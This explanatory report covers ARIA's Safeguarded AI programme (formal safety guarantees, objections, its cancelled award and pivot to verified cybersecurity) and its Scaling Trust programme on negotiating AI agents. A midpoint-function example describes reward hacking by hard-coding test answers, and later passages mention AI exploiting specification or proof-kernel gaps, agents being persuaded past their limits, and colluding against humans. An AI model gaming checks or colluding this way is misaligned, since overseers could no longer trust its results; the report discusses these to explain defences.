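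The bound of 0.0011 applies to the model, and may not hold for the real grid if the model's assumptions are wrong. For example, if engineers assumed that two power stations fail independently, a storm that knocks out both at once could cause a blackout even though the certificate contains no mathematical error.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification that provably holds in the model will hold in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For the grid, if ε is one in a million, the model stays correct for all 1,000 steps with probability about 0.999. Adding the remaining 0.001 to the certificate's bound gives a total risk of at most 0.0021. If ε is one in a thousand, the model is likely to be wrong at some point, and the guarantee is almost useless.

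Engineers cannot derive ε from a proof, so they have to estimate it from past data and their own judgement, the sort of evidence Dalrymple found inadequate in ordinary testing. A grid operator at least has years of records to use. The runtime monitor can also detect a model that is slowly becoming less accurate, but it offers less protection against a sudden event that leaves no time for the backup to act.

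### The money and the first projects

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas, and Dalrymple intended each to refute a sceptical claim. The tooling area, which he originally called "scaffolding", was meant to counter the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The machine learning area was meant to counter the claim that, even if such specifications are possible, AI systems trained to meet them would be uncompetitive. The applications area was meant to show that organisations would use the results.

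The largest single sum was for machine learning, where ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to one non-profit organisation. The biggest part of the tooling budget went to software, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* describes projects of 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue. ARIA's call for application teams, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), outlined a round of pilots followed by a few larger projects.

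| Area | Work | Money offered | Projects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Theory: languages for world models, specifications and certificates | £3.5m | 22 funded | ARIA |
| Tooling | Software and user interfaces | £14.2m | 3 to 6 expected | Innovate UK Business Connect |
| Tooling | Social, legal and economic questions | £3.4m | 6 funded | ARIA |
| Machine learning | Preparation of full proposals | £1m | Up to 5 expected | ARIA |
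| Machine learning | Main research effort | £18m | 1 expected | ARIA |
| Applications | Pilots | £5.4m | About 10 expected | ARIA |
| Applications | Working products | £8.4m | 2 to 4 expected | ARIA |

These sums add up to £53.9 million, which would have left about £5 million for everything else, including a planned second round of social research. The total for working products is slightly uncertain because ARIA's call gives both £8.4 million and £8.2 million. ARIA later cancelled the main machine-learning award and the second round of applications, so the table shows the original plan, not actual spending.

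The 22 theory projects were supposed to contribute to one document, about as long as a dissertation, that would define the languages for the whole programme. Many of their titles refer to category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Category theory suits the aim of combining separate models, such as linking a model of an epidemic to a model of the power grid to show how a lockdown changes demand. But asking so many theorists for one usable language was optimistic, and the software teams could not finish without it.

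One project on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", resembles the grid example. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads it. A supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average, like the function B when c is zero. Temporal logic expresses requirements about the order and timing of events, such as "whenever the power fails, it comes back". The project therefore concerns certificates for requirements beyond avoiding unsafe states. Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, leads another project, on certifying AI agents.

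In the social research, Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads work on AI systems that follow the law, and other work looks at ways to combine different people's safety preferences. Giacobbe also belongs to a team studying how to verify an AI system's safety without exposing private information (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists all six teams). Such verification could matter to frontier companies, which would be reluctant to hand a model to a regulator or a rival.

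ARIA has singled out SAILS, an application pilot on pharmaceutical supply chains by the start-up HASH. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people working in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified promising uses for the method. This is roughly what ARIA asked the pilots to do. The work shows that the industry has suitable problems, but ARIA's account does not include the result the programme needed, a controller with a proven safety bound.

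The applications call left out verified software, where the world model can be very simple, because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. ARIA wanted to change people's minds about physical systems, which are harder. It returned to software in 2026, when it turned the programme towards cybersecurity.

The schedule was also tight. Under the plan of April 2025, the software teams would finish in August or September 2027, and the application teams would deliver products or real trials by the end of that year. Prototypes would have helped, but the application teams would have had the finished tools for only a few months.

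### Bengio's role

ARIA appointed Yoshua Bengio as scientific director of the programme in August 2024. He received the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) says his role is to advise the whole programme, particularly on machine learning and applications. Bengio was already working on efficient ways to obtain strong assurance that an AI system will not take harmful actions, and he later founded the laboratory LawZero.

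Bengio's approach probably influenced the machine-learning call. Dalrymple's thesis required certificates that a program could check, whereas the call also allowed neural networks to estimate the probability of harm, with guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computing power. Such methods, which Bengio had proposed, are more practical for complicated world models, but a user with limited computing power may not know how far the estimate is from the truth.

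Dalrymple and Bengio were also to support the organisation that won the £18 million. ARIA attached unusual conditions to the award because a tool that can build an AI system to any specification can also build one to a harmful specification. ARIA's *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) asked for governance strong enough to keep the organisation's decisions in line with the interests of humanity. Dalrymple wanted the tooling to be open source, but he expected the machine-learning team to keep most of its inventions secret. ARIA also reserved the right to fund nobody, which was sensible because few organisations could have both met these conditions and done the research.

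### Objections to mathematical guarantees

The most serious objection is that nobody can write an adequate world model for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, engineers could not collect enough accurate data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that proposals that depend on biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and noted that scientists do not know the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA.

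Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, since that depends on facts about human cells. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest that the model instead allow for many possible behaviours and that the proof cover them all. This works when the range is narrow, as with demand for electricity. But if the model allows for anything people might conceivably do after reading a chatbot's advice, hardly any useful chatbot will pass.

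Another reply in the paper is that an AI system that could seriously threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But a dangerous AI might need to succeed only once, and its knowledge might take a form that no human can read. The gatekeeper's model must meet a much higher standard, because it has to be almost always right and people have to be able to audit it.

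Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. A company that tests its model assumes that future users will resemble the testers. Writing such assumptions into a world model lets outsiders challenge them. This is a good reason to write world models, even if one has little confidence in the final probability.

In the comments on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a collaborator of Tegmark's argued that engineers can design systems to be verifiable from the start, so they do not need to verify whatever system they already have. Another commenter, who strongly favours attaching proofs to software, still found the proposals that Dickson criticised "wildly unrealistic".

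Designing systems so that they can be verified is a persuasive answer for software and for machines in controlled surroundings, but it does not help with the human body, which nobody designed. ARIA's criteria for applications reflect this difference. They required problems that scientists already understand and that do not become unpredictable when starting conditions change slightly. Grid balancing fits these criteria well. Epidemics and personalised teaching, which ARIA also listed as possibilities, look much more doubtful.

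Another objection is that a specification may omit something important. An AI system that is good at meeting a specification will exploit any gap between it and what people intended, so small omissions become more dangerous as the system becomes more capable.

Dalrymple's sample specification shows how easily this can happen. It counts harm only to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. If "nothing" means that the grid has no controller, a blackout would soon follow and harm many people anyway. The specification would then overlook most of the harm a bad controller did to them. An engineer who noticed this problem could fix it by comparing the AI with the existing control system.

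Dalrymple and colleagues recommend limited specifications that experts can write by hand, such as rules against collisions, and cautious ones that forbid more than necessary. AI systems could help by finding cases in which two draft specifications disagree, so that people can decide which one they meant. Publishing the specifications would also let outsiders look for omissions. These measures should work fairly well for a controller built for one task. But a general assistant can do harm in so many ways that a list of limited rules is unlikely to cover them all, and a definition of harm broad enough to cover them is the hardest kind of specification to write.

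A more familiar problem is that formal verification takes a great deal of specialist labour, even for fairly simple software. Chip designers, who have long used it, prove smaller parts of a design correct and still test the whole by simulation. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the difficulty is fundamental, because even simplified versions of the problem of an AI system verifying itself are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

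Young's result is less damaging than it sounds, because computers routinely solve many practical examples of NP-complete problems. ARIA's machine-learning call proposed using neural networks to guide the search. A correct solution is also quick to check once found, and certificates rely on this property.

Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the work of writing proofs, and they pointed out that a good specification and a good verification method can be reused for many later AI systems. Tests have to be repeated for each new model. This objection should weaken more than the others as AI improves, but easier proofs would not make a poor world model more accurate.

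Even a technically successful programme would have needed customers. Hatfield-Dodds likes using AI to write verified software, but he does not see it as a substitute for making general-purpose AI safe, because a developer that offered only verified systems would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple anticipated this argument and chose industries where AI is too unreliable to be widely used. ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid in 2022/3 at £7 billion. A controller that cut this by 1 per cent would save £70 million a year, more than the programme's entire budget.

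That is a good reason for a grid operator to take an interest, but it doesn't give a frontier company a reason to restrict a chatbot that already sells well. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes a legal ban on artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most human work, unless its developer can provide quantitative safety bounds, much as the law requires of new drugs. He also describes an automated method that extracted a simple algorithm for adding numbers from a neural network, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved the code correct for all numbers. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it is very far from a bound on the behaviour of a frontier model. If a government passed his law before anyone could produce such a bound, it would in effect be banning the technology.

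## Why ARIA cancelled part of Safeguarded AI and turned to cybersecurity

ARIA wanted the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI to train frontier models to write world models, specifications and certificates reliably. In spring 2025 it offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to prepare full proposals (ARIA, 2025). The main call opened on 25 June. One winner would receive £18 million and work from the beginning of 2026 until the programme ended in December 2027.

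Companies and universities could not host the research, though they could set up a separate British non-profit to do so. Applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. They could write up to 40 pages on how they would run the organisation, but only 10 on the research. ARIA set a deadline of 1 October and planned to tell applicants the result on 17 November.

The call also asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, and to predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for the progress AI would make anyway. This was a test of additionality, meaning whether the funding would achieve something that would not happen without it. Within months, Dalrymple concluded that the award would probably not meet that test.

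Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose nobody. He expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon, so a dedicated team seemed much less useful than before. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Ant Rowstron, then chief technology officer, replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised he could stop it. He quickly agreed, as did Ilan Gur, then chief executive. ARIA announced the change on 28 November 2025 in an interview with Dalrymple.

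Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the second round of applications, which would have paid for working products in areas such as energy and clinical trials. It let the existing pilots finish and considered extending a few. By May, Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. Ammann had helped run the programme as its technical specialist since before it began. ARIA later moved Safeguarded AI into Trust Everything, Everywhere, the opportunity space that also contains Scaling Trust.

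### The first reason: models improved faster than expected

Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He supported this with measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR establishes how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses this to calculate each model's "time horizon". A model with a horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

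| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last two from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR's correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the 2025 figures are probably a little high. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The trend shows that models improved quickly up to early 2026,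 but it gives no useful figure for the strongest models released since.

Estimates of how quickly the horizon doubles vary. METR found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days if it counted only progress since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for a stricter version of the measure that requires the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

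Over a two-year award, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 11 if it doubled every seven months, 64 if it doubled every four months, and nearly 300 if it doubled every 89 days. Even at the slowest of these rates, a small team with £18 million would have struggled to stay ahead of models that anyone could rent.

METR's tasks are not proofs, however, and a grid operator needs far better than a 50 per cent success rate. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025), which ARIA cites in its cybersecurity call, provides a more relevant measure. Off-the-shelf models received 12,504 formal specifications and, for each one, had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, three languages for verified programming.

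This supports Dalrymple's decision as far as software is concerned, but it is much weaker evidence about physical systems, where the main difficulty is describing the world accurately. By dropping the later applications too, ARIA gave up most of its chance to find out whether frontier models could help there.

### The second reason: nobody was about to agree on gatekeepers

The new programme thesis, which Ammann published in May 2026, added a political reason. Dalrymple had hoped that a successful demonstration would help bring about an agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann wrote that such an international agreement had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

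ARIA gave a related reason for dropping the later applications. It had wanted to show a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chatbot, in case developers withheld the most dangerous models from the public. ARIA said the pace of AI progress had since disproved the idea that developers might withhold them.

Ammann's judgement about international agreement is plausible, but she gives little evidence for it. It also undermines the original plan more than the first reason does. Better models could have made gatekeepers cheaper to build, which Dalrymple could have presented as good news. But if no government or company intends to require gatekeepers, cheaper ones will not change how they release AI.

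### Tools for fleets of AI agents

Ammann observes that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. She wants agents to supply proofs with their code, and she moved the £18 million into the tools they would need. Here, an AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using other programs, and a "fleet" is many agents working in parallel.

The theory projects are still trying to define a common language for describing systems. It must describe both sudden events, such as a switch opening, and gradual ones, such as a battery running down. It must also handle cases where the probabilities are known and cases where they are unknown. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use. By late September 2026, at least seven of the 22 theory projects had closed, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.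 Some may have finished on time, since the original schedule called for the theorists to deliver a complete definition that month.

The infrastructure projects are building something like a database for proofs. Existing proof software suits a few people typing text, whereas Ammann expects many agents to try different routes to the same proof, each with its own copy of the work. The database would accept a theorem only if it came with a valid proof. Other agents could then build on the theorem without trusting the agent that found it. The database would also keep failed attempts, so that people could see how the agents reached a result.

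People would no longer have to read every proof, but they would have to read the specifications and assumptions much more carefully, because any remaining mistake is likely to be there. The programme's human review part is therefore developing ways to show people what they have overlooked. For example, a tool might find a strange situation that a specification allows and show it to the engineer, who would decide whether it is acceptable.

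The fourth part, on social integration, covers who should decide how much risk is acceptable and how one organisation can rely on another's proof. For example, a regulator that receives a proof from a company needs to know that the proof applies to the system actually in use.

Ammann describes three ways the programme could have an impact. The direct route is for ARIA to pay for verified components that users can compare with what they have now. Researchers and companies could also adopt the open-source tools and build things ARIA never planned. Third, she hopes that working examples will change what engineers and regulators believe is possible. She expects the most important applications to appear after the programme ends in December 2027. That is reasonable for a set of tools, but it makes it hard to judge by the end of the programme whether the money was well spent.

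The cancellation also left no organisation to take over maintenance of the software. Under the 2025 plan, the non-profit that won the £18 million would have done so in autumn 2027. Ammann lists the long-term care of the tools among her unanswered questions. Open-source software that nobody maintains soon becomes unusable, so this question deserves an answer well before the money runs out.

### Why a proof is harder to game than a set of tests

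Consider a function mid(a, b) that should return the midpoint of two whole numbers, rounded down if necessary. Suppose the computer stores each number in a single byte, which holds values from 0 to 255. If a sum goes above 255, the computer subtracts 256 from it without warning. A programmer asks an AI system to write the function and supplies three tests:

- mid(2, 4) = 3
- mid(10, 20) = 15
- mid(0, 100) = 50

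The obvious method, adding the numbers and halving the result, passes all three. But for 100 and 200 the sum is 300, which the computer turns into 44, so the function returns 22.

A model can also pass by cheating, with code that recognises the three pairs and returns the stored answers. If the tests decide the model's reward during training, this code gets the same reward as a real solution, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

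Now suppose the programmer asks for a proof of this specification: whenever a ≤ b, the result m satisfies a ≤ m ≤ b. Three stored answers can't cover all 32,896 pairs, and the obvious method fails when a is 100 and b is 200.

A working version computes a + h, where h is half of b − a, rounded down. Since b − a is never negative, h lies between 0 and b − a. Adding a to all three gives a ≤ a + h ≤ b. Because b is at most 255, a + h always fits in the byte. A small program called the proof kernel can check each of these steps, regardless of who wrote them.

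The specification is still wrong, because a function that always returns *a* satisfies it for every pair. Checking the proof will not reveal the problem, since the proof is valid. The programmer must also require that *m* − *a* and *b* − *m* differ by at most 1. Even then, the specification does not limit how long the function takes to run, and attackers can sometimes work out secret data from a program's timing.

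Real examples have similar gaps. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes how the organisation behind Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very common compression library, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. That is an impressive result for models with no special training in proofs. On its own, however, this property would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged. It also doesn't cover a malicious file that no genuine compressor produced, which is what an attacker would send.

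Dalrymple is right that a proof-checking kernel gives feedback that is much harder to game than test results. But capable AI systems will look for weaknesses in the specification or in the kernel itself. ARIA invited teams to verify the proof-checking software because a flaw there could make false proofs look valid.

### The precedent: DARPA's verified helicopter

The main evidence that this approach can stop real attackers comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles while professional hackers tried to break it. Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS, now runs ARIA.

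The hackers first spent six weeks with the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, crashed its operator's computer and took control.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that prevents common memory errors. They proved that the aircraft would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that arrived. The hackers returned for another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, and could not break in.

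In the second, more demanding round, the researchers installed seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. It kept the verified, security-critical software apart from an ordinary Linux system, which ran an unverified camera program. Boeing used a similar arrangement on a helicopter that can fly with two pilots or none.

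This time the hackers started with full administrator rights over the Linux side, as if they had already broken in. In a test flight they destroyed the quadcopter's camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. After six weeks they had not escaped from the Linux side of either aircraft or broken in remotely. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

In the last phase, the researchers added a verified program that kept the aircraft inside a permitted area. It worked even when a maintenance worker had loaded malware or when a new camera contained malware.

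This is good evidence, although it comes from people who ran the programme and its scope was quite narrow. The tests assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and the remote attacks excluded physical access to the vehicle. Nobody claimed to have solved radio jamming, which stops valid messages from arriving. HACMS succeeded partly because it left a lot of software unverified and isolated it from anything important. Fisher and colleagues advise engineers to write new code together with its proof, because proving existing code correct is harder.

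The work was very expensive. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took 11, while a further nine went into research and better tools. ARIA's call gives the effort as about 27 person-years. The two sources may count different work, but few companies would pay for either amount.

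Verified software can still fail because of unverified code or a faulty description of the hardware. John Regehr's team found a few bugs of both kinds in CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine). The team tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs in total. Tests using six years of processor time found no bugs in CompCert's middle section, where all the other compilers had them.

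### The cybersecurity calls

ARIA published its £20 million call on 20 May 2026, arguing that AI had made cyberattacks much cheaper. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, The Straits Times reported.

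Companies can use the same models to find and fix their own bugs, but attackers may find the bugs first. Each fix also removes only one bug, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them. ARIA limits this claim to attacks that work purely by sending data to a computer, which it estimates account for 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks. Formal methods do little to prevent attacks that rely on human error, such as an employee giving away a password.

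Under the call, blue teams build components and prove that they are secure, and a central red team attacks the results. ARIA planned to give three to six blue teams roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and the red team £2 million to £3 million. A typical blue team has two to four technical staff and may spend up to about £200,000 on compute in each sprint.

A sprint lasts eight weeks:

1. The blue team builds and verifies a component in six weeks. The red team can watch throughout.
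2. The red team attacks it for one week and reports every attempt.
3. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

One of ARIA's suggested targets is the part of an SSH server that faces the internet. Administrators use SSH to control computers remotely, so a flaw in it can expose a huge number of machines. The team would have to prove that a stranger who sends arbitrary data cannot crash the server, make it malfunction or get in. A later sprint could add features, and the final aim might be a complete server that could directly replace existing ones.

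Short sprints make sense while models improve this quickly, because a target that was too hard in September may be feasible by March. However, ARIA's red team has only one week to attack, compared with six for the HACMS hackers. It has AI to help and can prepare while the blue teams work, but it must also cover several of them at once, so a component that survives has passed a weaker test than the HACMS helicopter did.

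Teams own the software they build but must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team takes no steps to sell or deploy its software within a year of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code. This rule is sensible because ARIA has no army or health service of its own to use the results.

By December 2026 ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million, more projects and slightly more money than it had planned. According to its programme page, the projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The page doesn't include the teams' names or any results. The first projects were due to start on 1 September, so no team could have completed more than one sprint by December.

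ARIA still accepts proposals from blue teams. It first planned to review them about monthly, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October as one cut-off date. ARIA now reviews them quarterly and may decide to fund none in any given round. Any team that joins in 2027 will have little time, because the work must end that November.

The sums for Safeguarded AI also exceed its stated budget. ARIA originally offered £21.1 million for tooling. Adding the £18 million from machine learning, £1 million for the early proposals, £5.4 million for the pilots and £22 million for cybersecurity gives £67.5 million, yet ARIA still describes Safeguarded AI as a £59 million programme. It may have awarded less than it offered, moved less than the full £18 million, or found money elsewhere. A revised budget would show which of these explains the difference.

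### Did ARIA adapt well, or did the companies overtake it?

In ARIA's defence, it stopped before paying out the £18 million. A conventional funder would probably have finished the competition, and a new laboratory might then have spent two years on skills that frontier models were acquiring anyway. ARIA's officials also admitted openly that the case for their own project had collapsed, which is rare. The applicants lost most, because they had been preparing long proposals and asking other funders for millions of pounds.

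A less flattering account is that ARIA could have seen the problem sooner. METR published its trend in March 2025, three months before ARIA opened the main call, and ARIA's own questions show that it knew general progress might overtake the winner. Dalrymple also needed Rowstron to tell him that stopping was possible, which supports ARIA's worry about whether anyone challenges its programme directors enough.

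The larger loss is the programme's ambition. Dalrymple wanted to change how the world uses powerful AI, and he deliberately chose physical systems over software. ARIA now mostly funds verified software. It said in November 2025 that its belief in the original vision was unchanged, but that is hard to reconcile with what it has since given up. The companies did overtake the original programme, and ARIA deserves credit mainly for noticing this before it had spent most of the money.

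Whether the replacement is better depends on the test that Dalrymple applied to the machine-learning award: would this happen soon without ARIA?

It is unclear whether the tools need public funding. Companies are unlikely to pay for much of the theory, but that could be because they do not expect to need it. The zlib result suggests they may not, because the team used ordinary models and an existing proof language. Ammann could argue that a compression library is tiny compared with the systems she has in mind, and that human-centred tools will fail at that scale. She may be right, but nobody has yet shown that they will.

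Dalrymple also expects frontier companies to train their models on the tools. He calls this a "win-win", since the models would get better at formal reasoning and the tools would become more useful as a result. But ARIA had required the winner of the cancelled award to work in a secure environment, so that its algorithmic ideas would not leak, and had asked applicants how they would decide which inventions to release. ARIA now plans to give the companies free material for improving their models. Proof-writing seems one of the safer skills to improve, though the gains will probably extend to mathematics and programming in general.

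The cybersecurity projects have a stronger case. Millions of organisations use the same SSH software, and each has a reason to let someone else pay for verifying it. A company might verify its own products, but it has less reason to publish a specification that its competitors can use. The main doubt is about timing, because if models keep improving, a proof that costs £3 million in 2026 may cost very little in 2028, and ARIA will only have brought it forward. But after the PHP episode, two years of extra protection could easily be worth £3 million, provided people install the new software.

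ARIA could check this at little cost by giving the blue team's specification to the newest off-the-shelf model at the start of each sprint and recording how much the model proves by itself. If the model proves most of it, ARIA should stop paying for proofs and spend the money on specifications and adoption, which the models are less likely to supply.

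## Scaling Trust: ARIA's research on AI agents that deal with one another

Scaling Trust is ARIA's programme on AI agents that work for different owners and have no particular reason to trust each other. A shopper's agent might haggle with a retailer's, or a hospital's agent might share records with a drug company's. Most groups of agents still work for a single owner, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, but groups with several owners are beginning to appear.

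Agents with different owners must negotiate, decide what to reveal and make promises that the other side can rely on, without a common authority over them. People do this with contracts and courts, which cost too much for small deals. *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA's thesis for the programme, gives the example of a delivery van whose agent pays residents' agents for the pollution it causes in their street. A contract over 2p of pollution would not be worth drafting, so councils either ban vehicles or let them through free.

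ARIA wants agents to be able to deal with each other directly. If they met on a platform owned by a large company, that company would set the rules, charge fees and see everything they did there.

### Two agents and a secret price limit

Suppose a furniture maker's agent wants to buy hinges from a supplier's agent. The furniture maker will pay at most £100 a box, and the supplier will accept no less than £80. Any price in between leaves both better off. But if either agent reveals its side's limit, the other can hold out for that price.

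A broker that both firms trusted could solve this problem. Each agent would tell the broker its limit, and the broker would announce the midpoint (here £90) or say that no deal was possible.

Cryptography can replace the broker with a calculation that the two agents carry out together. One well-known method, the garbled circuit, works roughly like this:

1. The agents write the broker's rule as a circuit, a long series of simple steps that each turn two bits (zeros or ones) into one.
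2. For every bit in the circuit, the buyer's computer invents two random passwords, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. Each step has four possible pairs of inputs. For each pair, the computer locks away the password for the correct output so that only those two input passwords together can open it. It shuffles the four locked results and sends them to the supplier.
3. The buyer's computer also sends the passwords for its own limit, which look random to the supplier. The supplier's computer collects the passwords for its limit through an exchange that hides from the buyer which ones it took.
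4. At each step, the supplier's computer can open exactly one of the four results, which gives it a password for a later step. At the end, the two computers share what they need to read the final passwords, and both learn the price.

If both computers follow the instructions, each firm learns only the price and whatever it can work out from the price. A dishonest buyer could send a circuit for a different rule, though versions of the method that use more computation detect this. One side may also learn the price first and stop before the other sees it. Cryptography cannot in general prevent this between two parties.

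Unfortunately, each firm in this example can work out the other's limit from the price. The supplier's agent knows that its own limit was £80 and that £90 is the midpoint, so the buyer's limit must be 2 × £90 − £80 = £100. Even though the cryptography worked perfectly, each firm can use the other's limit in the next negotiation.

The agents could choose a rule that reveals less. They might take a published market price, say £92, and calculate only whether both firms would accept it. The supplier then learns only that the buyer would pay at least £92. But if the market price is £105, the deal fails even though both firms would have gained from trading at £90. Somebody must also stop the supplier's agent from repeating the calculation with prices of its choice, including under a new name, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find any whole-pound limit below £1,024.

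Even when the limits are kept secret, an agent can still gain by lying about its own. Under the midpoint rule, a buyer's agent that claims a limit of £84 pays £82 instead of £90, but it loses the deal if it claims £79. Economists have proved that, in general, no rule can remove the incentive to lie and still complete every worthwhile trade, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or the firms are forced to take part.

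Trusted hardware can also replace the broker. It is a protected area of a chip that keeps its data encrypted and signs a statement identifying the program it is running. The firms check the statement, send in their limits and let the program calculate the price. This is usually much faster than a garbled circuit, but the firms have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a skilled attacker with access to the chip may be able to extract the secrets. The firms can still learn just as much from the midpoint as before.

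ARIA would use trusted hardware for low-value deals. It would use cryptography where more is at stake and either the calculation is small, such as comparing two prices, or the users can tolerate delay. Running a large language model under encryption, so that agents could haggle in words without exposing their instructions, would be vastly slower, so hardware is more practical for that.

Neither technique helps if the other side persuades an agent to abandon its limit. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) treats persuasion as a form of attack and asks researchers for defences against it. The techniques also can't confirm whether the hinges have arrived, which is one reason the programme funds ways to verify physical events. The techniques could also help two suppliers' agents fix prices in secret, and ARIA's thesis lists collusion against humans among the programme's risks.

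### The director and the budget

Alex Obadia directs the £49.8 million programme. He co-founded Flashbots, which makes software for the Ethereum blockchain, according to ARIA's programme page, *Scaling Trust*. He wrote the thesis with Nicola Greco, a cryptography researcher and investor who advises the programme. Both men come from the cryptocurrency world, where people often want to do without intermediaries. For many deals, a regulated broker whom the firms could sue would be simpler.

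Obadia and Greco argue that researchers can work on coordination separately from alignment, and make progress even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned". This is true of the price calculation, which hides the supplier's limit from the buyer's agent even if that agent behaves badly. But the calculation does not protect the furniture maker from its own agent, which knows the limit and could tell someone.

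In their design, an agent turns its owner's vague wishes into a precise security policy, negotiates a shared policy with other agents, chooses or invents a procedure that carries it out, and reports back with evidence. ARIA expects to spend most of the tooling money on negotiation and on the design of secure procedures. The plan of early 2026 looked like this:

| Part | Planned awards | Planned money | First awards |
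|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running the Arena | 1 partner, up to three years | About £10m | 3 organisations |
| Arena prizes | Quarterly prizes and a grand prize each season | £8m to begin with | Competition due to open in early 2027 |
| Tooling | 4 to 6 teams | £200,000 to £2m each | 7 projects |
| Research centres | 3 centres | £2m to £3m each | 2 theory teams in all |
| Exploratory research | 4 to 12 teams | £100,000 to £300,000 each | Included in the 2 above |

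At the top of every range, the total is £42.6 million, which leaves about £7 million for everything else, including help for organisations that adopt the tools. ARIA plans to start funding adoption in mid-2027.

The theory work has started slowly. ARIA has not said whether either of the two teams is one of the planned centres. It now accepts proposals for tooling and theory at any time and reviews them quarterly. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October 2026 as a cut-off date.

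### The Arena

The Arena is a public competition in which agents deal with each other while red teams try to make them break their owners' rules. ARIA planned to score each agent on utility (how well it completes its task) and security (how well it follows its owner's rules). Both scores are necessary because an agent that never communicates with other agents would leak no secrets but would be useless to its owner.

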